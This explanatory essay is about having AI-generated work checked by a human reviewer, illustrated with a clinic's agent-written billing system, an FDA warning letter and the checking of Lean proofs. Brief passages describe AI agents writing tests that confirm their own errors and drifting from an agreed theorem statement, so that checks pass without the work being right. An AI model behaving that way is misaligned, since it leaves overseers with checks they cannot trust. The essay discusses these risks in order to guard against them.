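# Having AI-generated work checked by a trusted reviewer, adviser or auditor

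## What delegated verification is and who takes part in it

Delegated verification means having a competent third party check work that one cannot judge oneself, and then acting on the verdict. House buyers do it when they hire a surveyor, and shareholders do it when they trust an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. AI has given many more people a reason to do it, because someone with no training can now get a working program, a legal brief, a market report or a mathematical proof from an AI system in an afternoon without being able to tell whether it is right. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) describe a related change in fields such as medicine, finance and law. A human worker used to carry out the task and answer for it, but now a machine can carry it out while the human remains responsible.

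The model from Huang and colleagues gives a reason why a layperson needs someone else to check AI work. In one version, the probability of catching an AI error is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort spent on checking and α is the checker's ability to spot errors. If α is zero, this probability is zero at every level of effort, so a person who cannot read code gains nothing by spending more time checking it. In the values used for illustration, the AI gets a task right 65% of the time, and a human who catches an error and redoes the task gets it right 75% of the time. A checker who catches half of the errors then raises the overall success rate from 65% to about 78%. Catching every error raises it only to about 91%, because some of the redone tasks are still wrong. The model covers workers who check output that they delegated themselves, so it leaves out a difficulty with outside reviewers,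 which is that the person paying for the check sees neither the reviewer's ability nor their effort.

### The roles, and a clinic

The owner is the person or body that will use the AI-generated work and bear the loss if it is wrong. The reviewer is the human third party who checks the work for the owner. Some reviewers are advisers, such as lawyers and accountants, who owe a client professional advice. Others are auditors, who test work or controls against stated criteria and issue an opinion that outsiders may read. A sign-off is the reviewer's statement that the work has passed. A relying party is anyone who acts on the reviewer's conclusion, whether or not they hired the reviewer.

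Suppose the owner of a small clinic, who cannot read code, wants software to book appointments and bill patients. An AI agent (a program that carries out a long task with little supervision) writes the whole system, and the owner hires a freelance engineer to check it before it goes live. A full review takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, or $4,000. A serious defect, such as billing patients twice whenever they move an appointment, would cost the clinic $50,000.

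On these figures, the review pays for itself only if it lowers the probability of a serious defect by at least 8 percentage points, since $4,000 is 8% of $50,000. The reduction depends on the initial probability of a serious defect and on the engineer's detection rate (the share of existing errors that a reviewer finds), and the owner knows neither. At a detection rate of 60%, ignoring repair costs, the review is worth buying if the initial probability is above roughly 13%.

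*The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes three parties to an assurance engagement: a practitioner who gives a conclusion on information, a responsible party who answers for that information, and intended users who read the conclusion. At least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party, and the responsible party must acknowledge its responsibility. The AI agent produced the work, but nobody can sue or bill it, so responsibility falls to the clinic owner, who is also the intended user. Under ICAEW's definition, the clinic has therefore bought something closer to advice, not assurance. That would change only if an outsider, such as a bank lending to the clinic, became an intended user of the engineer's report.

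### What a reviewer promises

Engineers, lawyers and auditors mean different things when they say "I've checked it", and none of them means that the work contains no errors.

The fullest statement of what engineers promise is the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, written jointly with the Association for Computing Machinery. Under the code, engineers who approve software should have good grounds for believing that it is safe, meets its specifications and has been properly tested. They should sign only documents that they agree with and that they either supervised or were competent to judge. When they review other people's work, they should be objective and frank and keep a proper record. An engineer's approval is therefore a promise about having good grounds for believing the software is sound. That promise also assumes that specifications exist, and a clinic owner who described the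 system to an agent in a few paragraphs may not have any. The code applies to everyone who claims to be a software engineer, but it is a code of ethics, and a freelancer's contract may promise much less.

The Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) require a lawyer to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice", and the official comment adds that such advice often involves unpleasant facts that a client would rather not confront. The lawyer owes these duties to the client. The commentary to Massachusetts's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 2.3* leaves open whether a lawyer who evaluates something for a third person's use owes that person any legal duty, but it states that everyone concerned should know who retained the lawyer.

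Auditors write for outsiders from the start. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of American public companies, puts the auditor's obligation to investors above the relationship with the company's management. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning none large enough to matter to their readers. The auditor must also be independent, in appearance as well as in fact, which means being free from any stake in the verdict and from pressure by those under examination. An auditor who cannot gather enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. The purpose of these requirements, according to Arruñada's *Observable but not verifiable* (2026), is an opinion that lets outsiders rely on assertions they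 could not verify themselves.

The clinic owner has probably never thought about these distinctions, and could naturally take a freelancer's "looks fine to me" as the kind of assurance an auditor gives.

### How checking AI output differs from checking a colleague

Firms had reviewers long before they had AI. Much of what is new is the low cost of producing work compared with checking it. When a colleague takes three weeks to write a program, the time spent writing limits how much there is to review, and AI generation removes that limit. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on AI-generated misinformation, found that two of the cheapest models produced an article for about 0.1 cents, while fact-checking one cost more than 20 cents, a ratio above 100. The gap was smaller for more expensive models. The fact-checker was also an AI agent, and a human would have cost far more, since 20 cents pays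 for about seven seconds of work at the clinic engineer's rate.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this gap. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. A growing range of work is therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and people have an incentive to deploy it even though it may only look correct. They note that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can verify in seconds, unlike a billing system. The theory's weak point is its assumption that humans must do the checking, since the fact-checking agent in *VEX-Bench* did some of it for cents. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the two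 share blind spots. How much of the gap machines can close depends on how far this is true.

The work of verification is also repeated. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures a scientific paper's argument once, but every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. The economic case for a sign-off is that only one competent person has to do this work, provided everyone else can trust the result.

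AI output also looks finished whether or not it is right. A colleague's draft tends to be rough where the colleague was unsure, and an experienced reviewer learns to slow down at clumsy paragraphs or apologetic code comments. Generated work is about equally polished throughout. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for pull requests, the sets of proposed changes that programmers submit to a software project. An AI agent's pull request can have plausible code, a well-written description and its own generated tests, and still leave the reviewer unsure how the code handles unusual cases or who will maintain it.

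AI-generated work may also lack an author who can explain it. Rahman and colleagues distinguish correctness from "reviewability", which is whether a change comes with enough context, evidence and human accountability for a reviewer to work on it productively. Correct code can be hard to review if nobody explains what it was for. They surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience, from 31 countries. Most respondents did not reject AI-written changes on principle. Their willingness to spend effort on a change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a stated rationale, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it afterwards. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, a burden that Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". Respondents also reported having more code to review. These findings are opinions and self-reports, not measurements of review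 time, and they come largely from projects where a human submitted the change and could be asked about it.

The clinic's engineer is worse off than that. The owner can explain what the system should do but doesn't know why the billing module rounds amounts the way it does. The engineer can ask the agent and will get a fluent answer, but that answer also needs checking.

### Why a review is a credence good

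A week later the engineer sends an invoice for $4,000 and a one-line report that no serious problems were found. The owner cannot tell whether the engineer read every file closely, skimmed a few, or opened none.

Economists call services like this credence goods. The buyer does not know what quality is needed and often cannot judge what the seller delivered, even afterwards. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, with repairs as a typical case. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of "search goods", which buyers can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of "experience goods", which buyers can judge once they have consumed them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, include lawyers and computer specialists among the sellers of credence goods.

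*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three kinds of abuse that recur in these markets, and each could happen at the clinic. The engineer could undertreat by skimming a system that needed a full reading, overtreat by rewriting modules that worked, or overcharge by billing 40 hours for ten hours of work. Field studies of other experts have found such abuse. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, 50 of whom recommended some. In a study of Austrian computer repair shops, the fraud consisted mostly of charging for too much working time, which is the main item on a freelancer's invoice. Nobody in these studies was reviewing code, though, and dentists and repairers profit from the treatment they recommend. A reviewer who only reports has less reason than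 they do to invent problems, but more reason to skip looking for them.

Markets can discipline such sellers under certain conditions. One condition in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model is that the buyer can verify which service the seller performed, or that the seller is liable for an insufficient one. A car owner, for example, can check that a part was replaced by asking the mechanic to leave the old one in the trunk. Similarly, an engineer who finds defects can list them for a second engineer to confirm, but a report of no defects gives the buyer nothing similar to check. The model sets aside the case where the buyer cannot observe the effort that goes into a diagnosis, and diagnosis is nearly all that a reviewer sells. Economists study that case as a principal-agent problem, in which one person pays for effort that only the other can see.

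The owner can't learn much about the engineer's review by waiting for problems either. Suppose one such system in five has a serious defect. An engineer who approves every system without reading any code will be right four times out of five. This is called rubber-stamping, which means signing off without a check that could have changed the verdict. The clinic would probably have a quiet first year even if the engineer had done this. If patients do complain about double bills, the owner learns that the engineer missed something, but not whether the engineer was careless, since careful engineers miss things too.

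The owner is therefore relying on one credence good to assess another, which can work. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), a proposal for a market in AI services, gives the example of electrical wiring. Homeowners could not tell a safe installation from a fire hazard, and insurers refused to cover buildings full of untested ones. In 1894 the insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark let people buy safe products without judging the safety themselves. But the insurers stood to lose money if the laboratory passed bad products, whereas a freelance engineer usually has no such stake. A toaster's design also stayed the same once certified, while an AI agent can rewrite the clinic's billing module the morning after the review, and the sign-off covers only the version that the engineer read.

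### Where the arrangement can break

A much-used definition from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, which Arruñada takes up, treats audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a material breach and reports it. An engineer who finds 60% of serious defects and reports 90% of those delivers 54%. For the clinic owner, things can also go wrong before the engineer starts reading and after the report arrives. In order of occurrence, the weak points are these:

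1. Scope, meaning what the owner asked the reviewer to examine and by implication left out. The owner says "check the code", and the engineer tests the booking pages and never opens the billing module.
2. Choice. The owner has to pick an engineer without being able to judge engineering, and goes by price, manner and a tidy website.
3. Incentives. The engineer earns the same $4,000 whether or not the reading is thorough, and may expect bad news to sour the relationship.
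4. Reading. An honest and capable engineer works through all of the code and still misses the double billing, because the code around it looks orderly.
5. The reviewer's own use of AI. The engineer pastes the code into a model much like the one that wrote it and passes on the answer. The two may make correlated errors, mistakes that both tend to miss together, so that the second check adds less than it seems to.
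6. Reliance. The owner keeps using the sign-off after the agent has changed the system, or shows it to an insurer who takes it to cover patient privacy, which the engineer never looked at.

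## Deciding what the reviewer should check, and against what standard

Checking a piece of work means comparing it with a standard, such as a specification, a law or a price list. Suppose the clinic's policy is to charge only for cancellations in the last 24 hours before an appointment, but its new software charges a patient $40 for cancelling 30 hours before. The engineer can read the code and confirm that it makes this charge every time, but can't tell that the charge is a mistake without seeing the policy, which the owner may never have written down.

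A reviewer can recognise some defects without a written standard. Any engineer who noticed patients paying twice for one appointment would report it, because everybody agrees that billing software shouldn't do that. A lot of ordinary reviewing relies on unwritten standards like this. They fail when the owner and the engineer disagree without realising it, for example about whether a system "works" if a power cut wipes out a day of bookings.

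### Errors in the text, and omissions

A legal brief may give the wrong date for a contract, and it may also fail to mention that the deadline for suing has passed. A reviewer who reads every line will at least see the wrong date, but the missing deadline isn't in the text for them to notice. To find it, they need a list of what the brief should contain, and that list has to come from a source other than the brief.

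Suppose the clinic's system has five serious defects. Three are mistakes in the agent's code, and two are things the agent never built, such as backups. An engineer who reads only the code and finds 60% of the mistakes in it will find 1.8 of the five defects on average, or 36%. Even a perfect reading would find only three. Experienced engineers do better because they have a mental list of what a system needs, so they will ask where the backups are. The owner is paying in large part for that list but has no way of knowing how long it is.

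A case from drug manufacturing shows both kinds of failure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), dated April 2, the firm told investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, and the firm had not adequately reviewed them. It had also sold its products without first carrying out process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces drugs that meet their specifications. When investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent "never told you it was required", in the words of the FDA's letter to the owner.

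A reviewer could have found inaccurate specifications by checking them against the regulations. Proofreading would have revealed the missing validation only to someone who already knew the law required it, and nobody at Purolea seems to have known. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, thought the FDA objected to the lack of review, not to the use of AI to draft documents. Richardson also thought no one at the firm understood manufacturing rules well enough to see that the AI was wrong.

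Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, the FDA requires an authorised human from its quality unit, the part of a drug firm that approves or rejects products, to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". On its own, that rule would do little about a step the agent never mentions. The FDA also recommended that the firm engage a qualified consultant to audit all six of its systems (quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labelling, and laboratory controls) and then evaluate whether the corrections were complete and effective. Such an audit starts from the regulations and checks the firm's files against them, so it is better suited to finding omissions such as a missing validation study. The owner remains legally responsible, whoever does the checking.

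The case is weaker evidence about AI than it may look. The same inspection found insects and filth in the plant, and the firm had released drugs without testing them for microbes. It had also relied on its suppliers' certificates of analysis without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. A firm this careless might well have skipped validation without AI. The AI agents probably only added official-looking documents, which could make an owner feel that the firm was complying with the rules.

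### What a machine can check

The engineer's time is expensive, so it makes sense to leave to a machine whatever a machine can settle. For most kinds of work the division looks something like this:

| Work | A machine can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the program gives the expected result on each test | Whether the expected results are right, and whether the tests cover what the business does |
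| Legal brief | Whether each cited case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the case supports the argument, and whether the brief ignores a stronger case against it |
| Market report | Whether the figures match their sources and the sums add up | Whether the figures answer the client's question |
| Mathematical proof | Whether each step follows from earlier ones | Whether the definitions and the theorem say what the author means |

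The right-hand column always includes the standard itself. For instance, a citation look-up can confirm every case cited in a brief even when the brief argues the wrong point.

The usual problem with checking AI-written code is that the agent writes the tests as well as the program. Suppose the agent mistakes a moved appointment for a new one. It will write code that bills the patient again and a test that expects two bills, so the test will pass. That pass shows only that the agent was consistent. The expected results need to come from someone who knows how the clinic works. The owner can supply them without reading any code: "A patient books a $120 visit for Monday and moves it to Thursday. Total charged: $120." The engineer can turn twenty such examples into tests in a few hours, and should keep the tests where the agent cannot edit them.

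### The Yang–Mills proof

Mathematicians have handed more of their checking to machines than almost anyone else, yet much is still left for people to check. Many of them use Lean, a programming language in which theorems and proofs are written as code and a small program called the kernel checks the proofs. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel's acceptance of a proof means that the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. This rules out unfinished proofs and placeholders for missing arguments. But the check is meaningful, according to the manual, only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning and the imported libraries are trustworthy.

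A small error can make a formal statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The two lines rule out solutions in all "natural numbers", but natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, yet it compiles. Someone would notice this error when trying to prove the statement, since a false statement can't be proved. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved, so the proof would not expose the mistake.

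Specialists make such mistakes too. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of formal statements of famous problems. According to its correction log, the maintainers closed a loophole in April 2026 in the statement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They removed another fault from that statement in June, but it came back in July and was removed again in September. An independent review in September also led to a correction in the Yang–Mills statement. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released a proof that month about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, with about 230,000 lines of Lean code, and critics questioned whether its formal statement matched the informal one.

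Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that it is. The company described its new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for them. A committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, took on the Yang–Mills proof. They had a prose standard to start from in Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, which sets out what the prize problem asks for. Arthur Jaffe was also on the committee.

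The written proof ran to 1,147 pages. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee checked the Lean version first and left those pages for later. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the usual ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. They did not need to follow the argument line by line, because Lean's kernel does that.

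Douglas and colleagues wrote in their statement of November 25 that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

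A result from earlier in the year shows how a test in this field can be too weak. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to prove that a free field, whose particles never interact, satisfies a standard list of axioms for quantum field theories in four dimensions. A correct proof that merely some theory satisfies those axioms therefore need not establish anything about Yang–Mills. OpenAI's test may have had a different weakness.

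The committee thus accepted that the proof was valid and that it concerned the right theory. It also criticized OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier work on which the construction rests, a criticism no proof checker could have produced. On November 25 it released the rest of OpenAI's material, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew of. The prize problem also requires a proof of the "mass gap", roughly that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and that half was still unsolved in late November.

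Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, went much faster. Levent Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. The check was quick mainly because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. The Yang–Mills committee, by contrast, was still comparing definitions eight days after OpenAI's announcement. Most of the human effort in such a check goes into setting the standard, which people can do before there is anything to review.

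Checking only the standard can greatly reduce how much a reviewer has to read, even when the standard is long. The company Axiom used dozens of AI agents to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). A Xena post puts the crucial definitions at around 5,600 lines, so a person who wants to know what Axiom proved has to read about one line in 7,700. But the post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list, and considered Axiom's proof of the statement the best evidence that it is right.

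Agents may alter an agreed statement during a long project, so agreeing on it at the start is not enough. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this problem "statement drift" in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*. They held their agents to a shared blueprint, under human supervision, while the agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. For the final check, the Lean manual describes a tool called Comparator. Someone writes the theorem in a trusted place where whoever supplies the proof cannot alter it, and the tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. The clinic owner's twenty worked examples serve the same purpose for the billing system, although they cover far less than a theorem does.

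Correctness is also only one possible standard. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance. It also explains that the principles behind the rules for the institute's $1 million prize for each problem concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, which the institute expects to take an arduous effort. Software buyers such as the clinic could similarly ask for code that works today, or for code that another engineer could understand and repair next year, and a system might pass one check and fail the other.

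### A scope for the clinic's system

The owner can write some of the standard alone, including the fees, the cancellation policy and which staff may see which records. But the owner can't list what a booking and billing system needs and this one lacks, for the same reason Purolea couldn't list process validation. The engineer should write that list before opening the code, because someone who has just read a program tends to think in terms of the parts it has. An engineer who writes the list alone could also leave off whatever is tedious to check, so the owner could pay a different engineer another $100 to spend an hour looking for gaps in it.

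A scope for the 40 hours might then read as follows. It applies to version 1.0 of the system and to no other.

| Item | Standard | Evidence the engineer must show | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | The clinic's written fee rules and the owner's twenty worked examples, including moved, cancelled and part-paid appointments | The amount charged in each example beside the amount expected, and the test files | 12 |
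| Booking | One patient per clinician per slot; moving an appointment frees the old slot | Results of tests in which two people try to book the same slot at once | 8 |
| Access to records | The owner's list of staff roles and what each may see | A log of attempts to open records from every role, and from outside without a password | 8 |
| Recovery | After a failure, the clinic is running again within four hours and has lost no more than one day of data | A dated record of an actual recovery from a backup | 4 |
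| Missing functions | The engineer's list, written before reading the code: refunds, failed payments, a record of who changed what, and so on | The list, with each entry marked present, absent or not examined | 4 |
| Report | Every item above has a result | The report itself, with the exclusions on its first page | 4 |

The column for evidence matters most to an owner who cannot judge the work. "Backups checked" could mean that the engineer saw a setting switched on, whereas a dated record of a recovery means that someone shut the system down and got the data back. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) is a good model. It lists each check with its result and details such as the time it finished. All 175,187 modules of the code had compiled with no errors, and two other checks were still running when Sutherland last updated the page. A reader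 who knows no number theory can see which checks have finished.

Exclusions belong in the scope as well, each with the name of whoever covers it instead:

- The card company's payment service. The engineer checks that the clinic's system sends it the right amounts, and the card company answers for the rest.
- Whether the clinic's rules on patient records satisfy privacy law. This needs a lawyer.
- Whether the fee rules are the ones the clinic wants. The owner decides.
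- Any version after 1.0. Nobody covers this until the owner orders another check.

An exclusion with no name beside it is a risk that the owner has accepted, perhaps without noticing.

A sign-off can be accurate and still be useless to the client if it doesn't cover the claim the client cares about. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 shows how this could happen. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not even state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than it did, but a reader told only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think a machine had checked the proof of the conjecture.

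This could happen at the clinic without anyone being dishonest. The engineer is asked for a quick check, spends eight hours on the booking pages, and truthfully reports, "I tested the booking pages and found no serious defects," while the double billing is still there. Outside audits of AI companies can have the same problem on a larger scale.

Suppose, as before, that one such system in five has a serious defect, and that only a tenth of those defects are in the booking pages. An engineer who examines only those pages, and finds 60% of the defects in them, will catch one in 1.2% of reviews. If the defect would cause a $50,000 loss, the eight-hour review is worth $600 but costs $800. A clean report lowers the probability of a serious defect only from 20% to about 19%. If the engineer examined the whole system at the same detection rate, the review would cost $4,000 and be worth $6,000, and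 a clean report would lower the probability to about 9%. The owner will probably find the eight-hour report as reassuring as a full one, unless it lists billing among the things the engineer did not examine.

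## Choosing a reviewer one cannot judge oneself

The $6,000 value of a full review at the clinic rested on the assumption that the engineer finds 60% of serious defects, but the owner has no way to confirm that figure. Philosophers use the term "novice/expert problem" for the difficulty of judging an expert without being one. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

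### How much the choice matters

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a reviewer's sign-off should change confidence that a system is sound. Suppose that 70% of systems like the clinic's are sound, rather than the 80% used so far. A careful engineer passes 95% of the sound systems and 40% of the unsound ones. A rubber-stamper passes 95% of both and rejects the rest only to look careful. If each reviewed 1,000 systems, the results would be as follows.

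| | Careful engineer | Rubber-stamper |
|---|---|---|
| Sound systems passed, out of 700 | 665 | 665 |
| Unsound systems passed, out of 300 | 120 | 285 |
| Share of passed systems that are sound | 85% | 70% |
| Expected loss averted per review | $9,000 | $750 |

The 85% is 0.95 × 0.70 divided by (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30). Multiplying the initial odds that the system is sound, 7 to 3, by the likelihood ratio gives the same result in odds form. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the engineer is to pass a sound system than an unsound one. For the careful engineer it is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. For the rubber-stamper it is 1, so approval leaves the owner's confidence at 70%.

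The careful engineer stops 180 of the 1,000 systems from causing a $50,000 loss, which makes each $4,000 review worth $9,000. The rubber-stamper stops 15. The owner could do as well by rolling a twenty-sided die and scrapping the system on a one. (Both figures ignore the cost of repairs and of rejecting sound systems by mistake.)

If half of the available engineers are rubber-stampers and the owner picks one at random, the review is worth $4,875 on average, barely more than its price. Being sure of getting a careful engineer would add $4,125 to that value. The owner can't tell much about the engineer from the verdict. Rubber-stampers approve more systems, but a clean report only raises the probability that the engineer is one from 50% to 55%, so the owner needs better evidence from another source.

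### What a layperson can go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. He was disagreeing with the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

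An engineer's arguments for approving a billing module consist mostly of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only experts can assess. The owner can still observe how two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He also mentions quick and smooth replies, but warns that coached witnesses can produce those too. In *Experts*, a later handbook chapter, Grundmann gives debating performance little weight because a quack may debate as well as a real expert, or better.

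AI makes fluent answers to objections even weaker evidence of expertise, since an engineer who has never opened the code can get them from a model. Grundmann describes a man, Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can immediately get the answer to any question from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's answers are nearly always right, but Grundmann denies that Max is an expert, because he can't reason from mathematical evidence himself. An engineer who relied on a model for every answer would be in the same position, and an interview might not reveal it.

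The owner can learn more from an interview by keeping to subjects they know. An engineer who reads the cancellation policy and asks what happens when a patient moves an appointment the night before, then cancels it, has found a real gap in the rules. The owner can see that without reading any code. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, defends a similar inference in ethics: if a friend's moral judgment has proved good wherever I can assess it, I have some reason to trust it where I can't. The inference is weaker at the clinic, because an engineer could understand fees well and still read code carelessly.

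Agreement between experts seems like stronger evidence, and Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show when it is. Call the two engineers X and Y. The likelihood ratio for approval by both is the ratio for X alone multiplied by

P(Y approves, given that X approves and the system is sound) / P(Y approves, given that X approves and the system is unsound).

If Y approves whatever X approves, both probabilities are 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. The same is true if Y reads only X's report and endorses 80% of X's approvals, provided the 80% is the same for sound and unsound systems. With the figures above, approval by two careful engineers who worked separately raises the owner's confidence to 93%. If the second followed the first, it stays at 85%. Even if Y reads X's report, Y's agreement counts, according to Goldman, if Y considered objections that X had missed and found answers to them.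 But the owner sees only two signatures, which don't show whether the checks were independent, since even two engineers who have never met could have put the code through the same model.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's general principle that opinions that are not independent add nothing. He argues that the formal argument for this principle depends on an illegitimate assumption. The two probabilities in the formula cancel only if they are equal, and they may not be when the owner knows little about X. An engineer who chooses to rely on a colleague has probably chosen with more skill than the owner could, so that choice is some evidence that the colleague is good.

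Credentials are easier to look up. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement among experts, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider basic. Grundmann objects that certificates and awards mainly show past expertise, and gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. Credentials are even weaker evidence that someone can review AI-written code. A computer science degree from 2015 shows that its holder could program in 2015, but not that they have learned how an agent's code tends to go wrong or will spend 40 hours reading it. A degree does help to exclude people who could not do the job at all.

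A reviewer's interests can also be a reason to rule them out. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The owner can ask whether the engineer earns a commission from the company that sells the AI agent. But Grundmann points out that people can be honest and impartial about a subject they know nothing about.

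Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such questions right in advance must have knowledge that others lack. Similarly, a car owner can see that a repair worked without knowing why.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that this may prove little. If new brake pads work well, the mechanic can fit brake pads, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. A clean code review is even harder to judge. Suppose the owner phones ten former clients whose systems the engineer approved, and eight of them have had no serious trouble. On the figures above, the chance of this result is 28% if the engineer is careful and 23% if the engineer is a rubber-stamper, even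 if every defect has had time to come to light, so the owner has learned almost nothing from the calls. The record may also be out of date, since last year's agents probably made different mistakes.

The defects an engineer has found make a better record. Once an engineer has shown a client how to produce a double bill, the client can repeat the steps and see the result, so the owner should ask former clients what the engineer found and whether they saw it happen. Their answers can show that the engineer looked and knew what to look for. Measuring how much the engineer missed requires a test with known errors.

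Levy's wider objection is that all five criteria only extend trust that people already have. We accept a professor's credentials because we already trust the university, and people who trust other institutions accept other credentials. Judging the evidence from scratch would take expertise. For example, to decide whether scientists agree too readily, a person must know how much researchers in that field should rely on each other's work. Levy compares a novice who attempts this to an expert who passes judgment on questions in someone else's field.

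Levy's main examples are long public disputes over climate change and COVID, in which both sides have impressive credentials and some participants set out to deceive. The clinic owner's situation is easier. Nobody is running a campaign to mislead the owner, who can also phone a reviewer's former clients, and Levy accepts that a record of repairs can help someone choose between two mechanics. Still, he is probably right about how most people would choose, and the owner is likely to ask somebody trustworthy for a name rather than go through Goldman's list.

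### Referrals and licences

The clinic's accountant recommends the engineer who built the accountant's website. The owner trusts the accountant and the accountant trusts the engineer, so it seems the owner can trust the engineer too. Computer scientists call a relation that passes along a chain like this "transitive". In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) noted that people often assume trust is transitive.

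Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, gives an example in which a recommendation fails although nobody lies. Bob is very happy with Carol's garage and recommends it to Alice, who gets worse service. Carol took such care over Bob's car because she is attracted to him. Bob's trust in Carol was justified, but his experience was no guide to Alice's.

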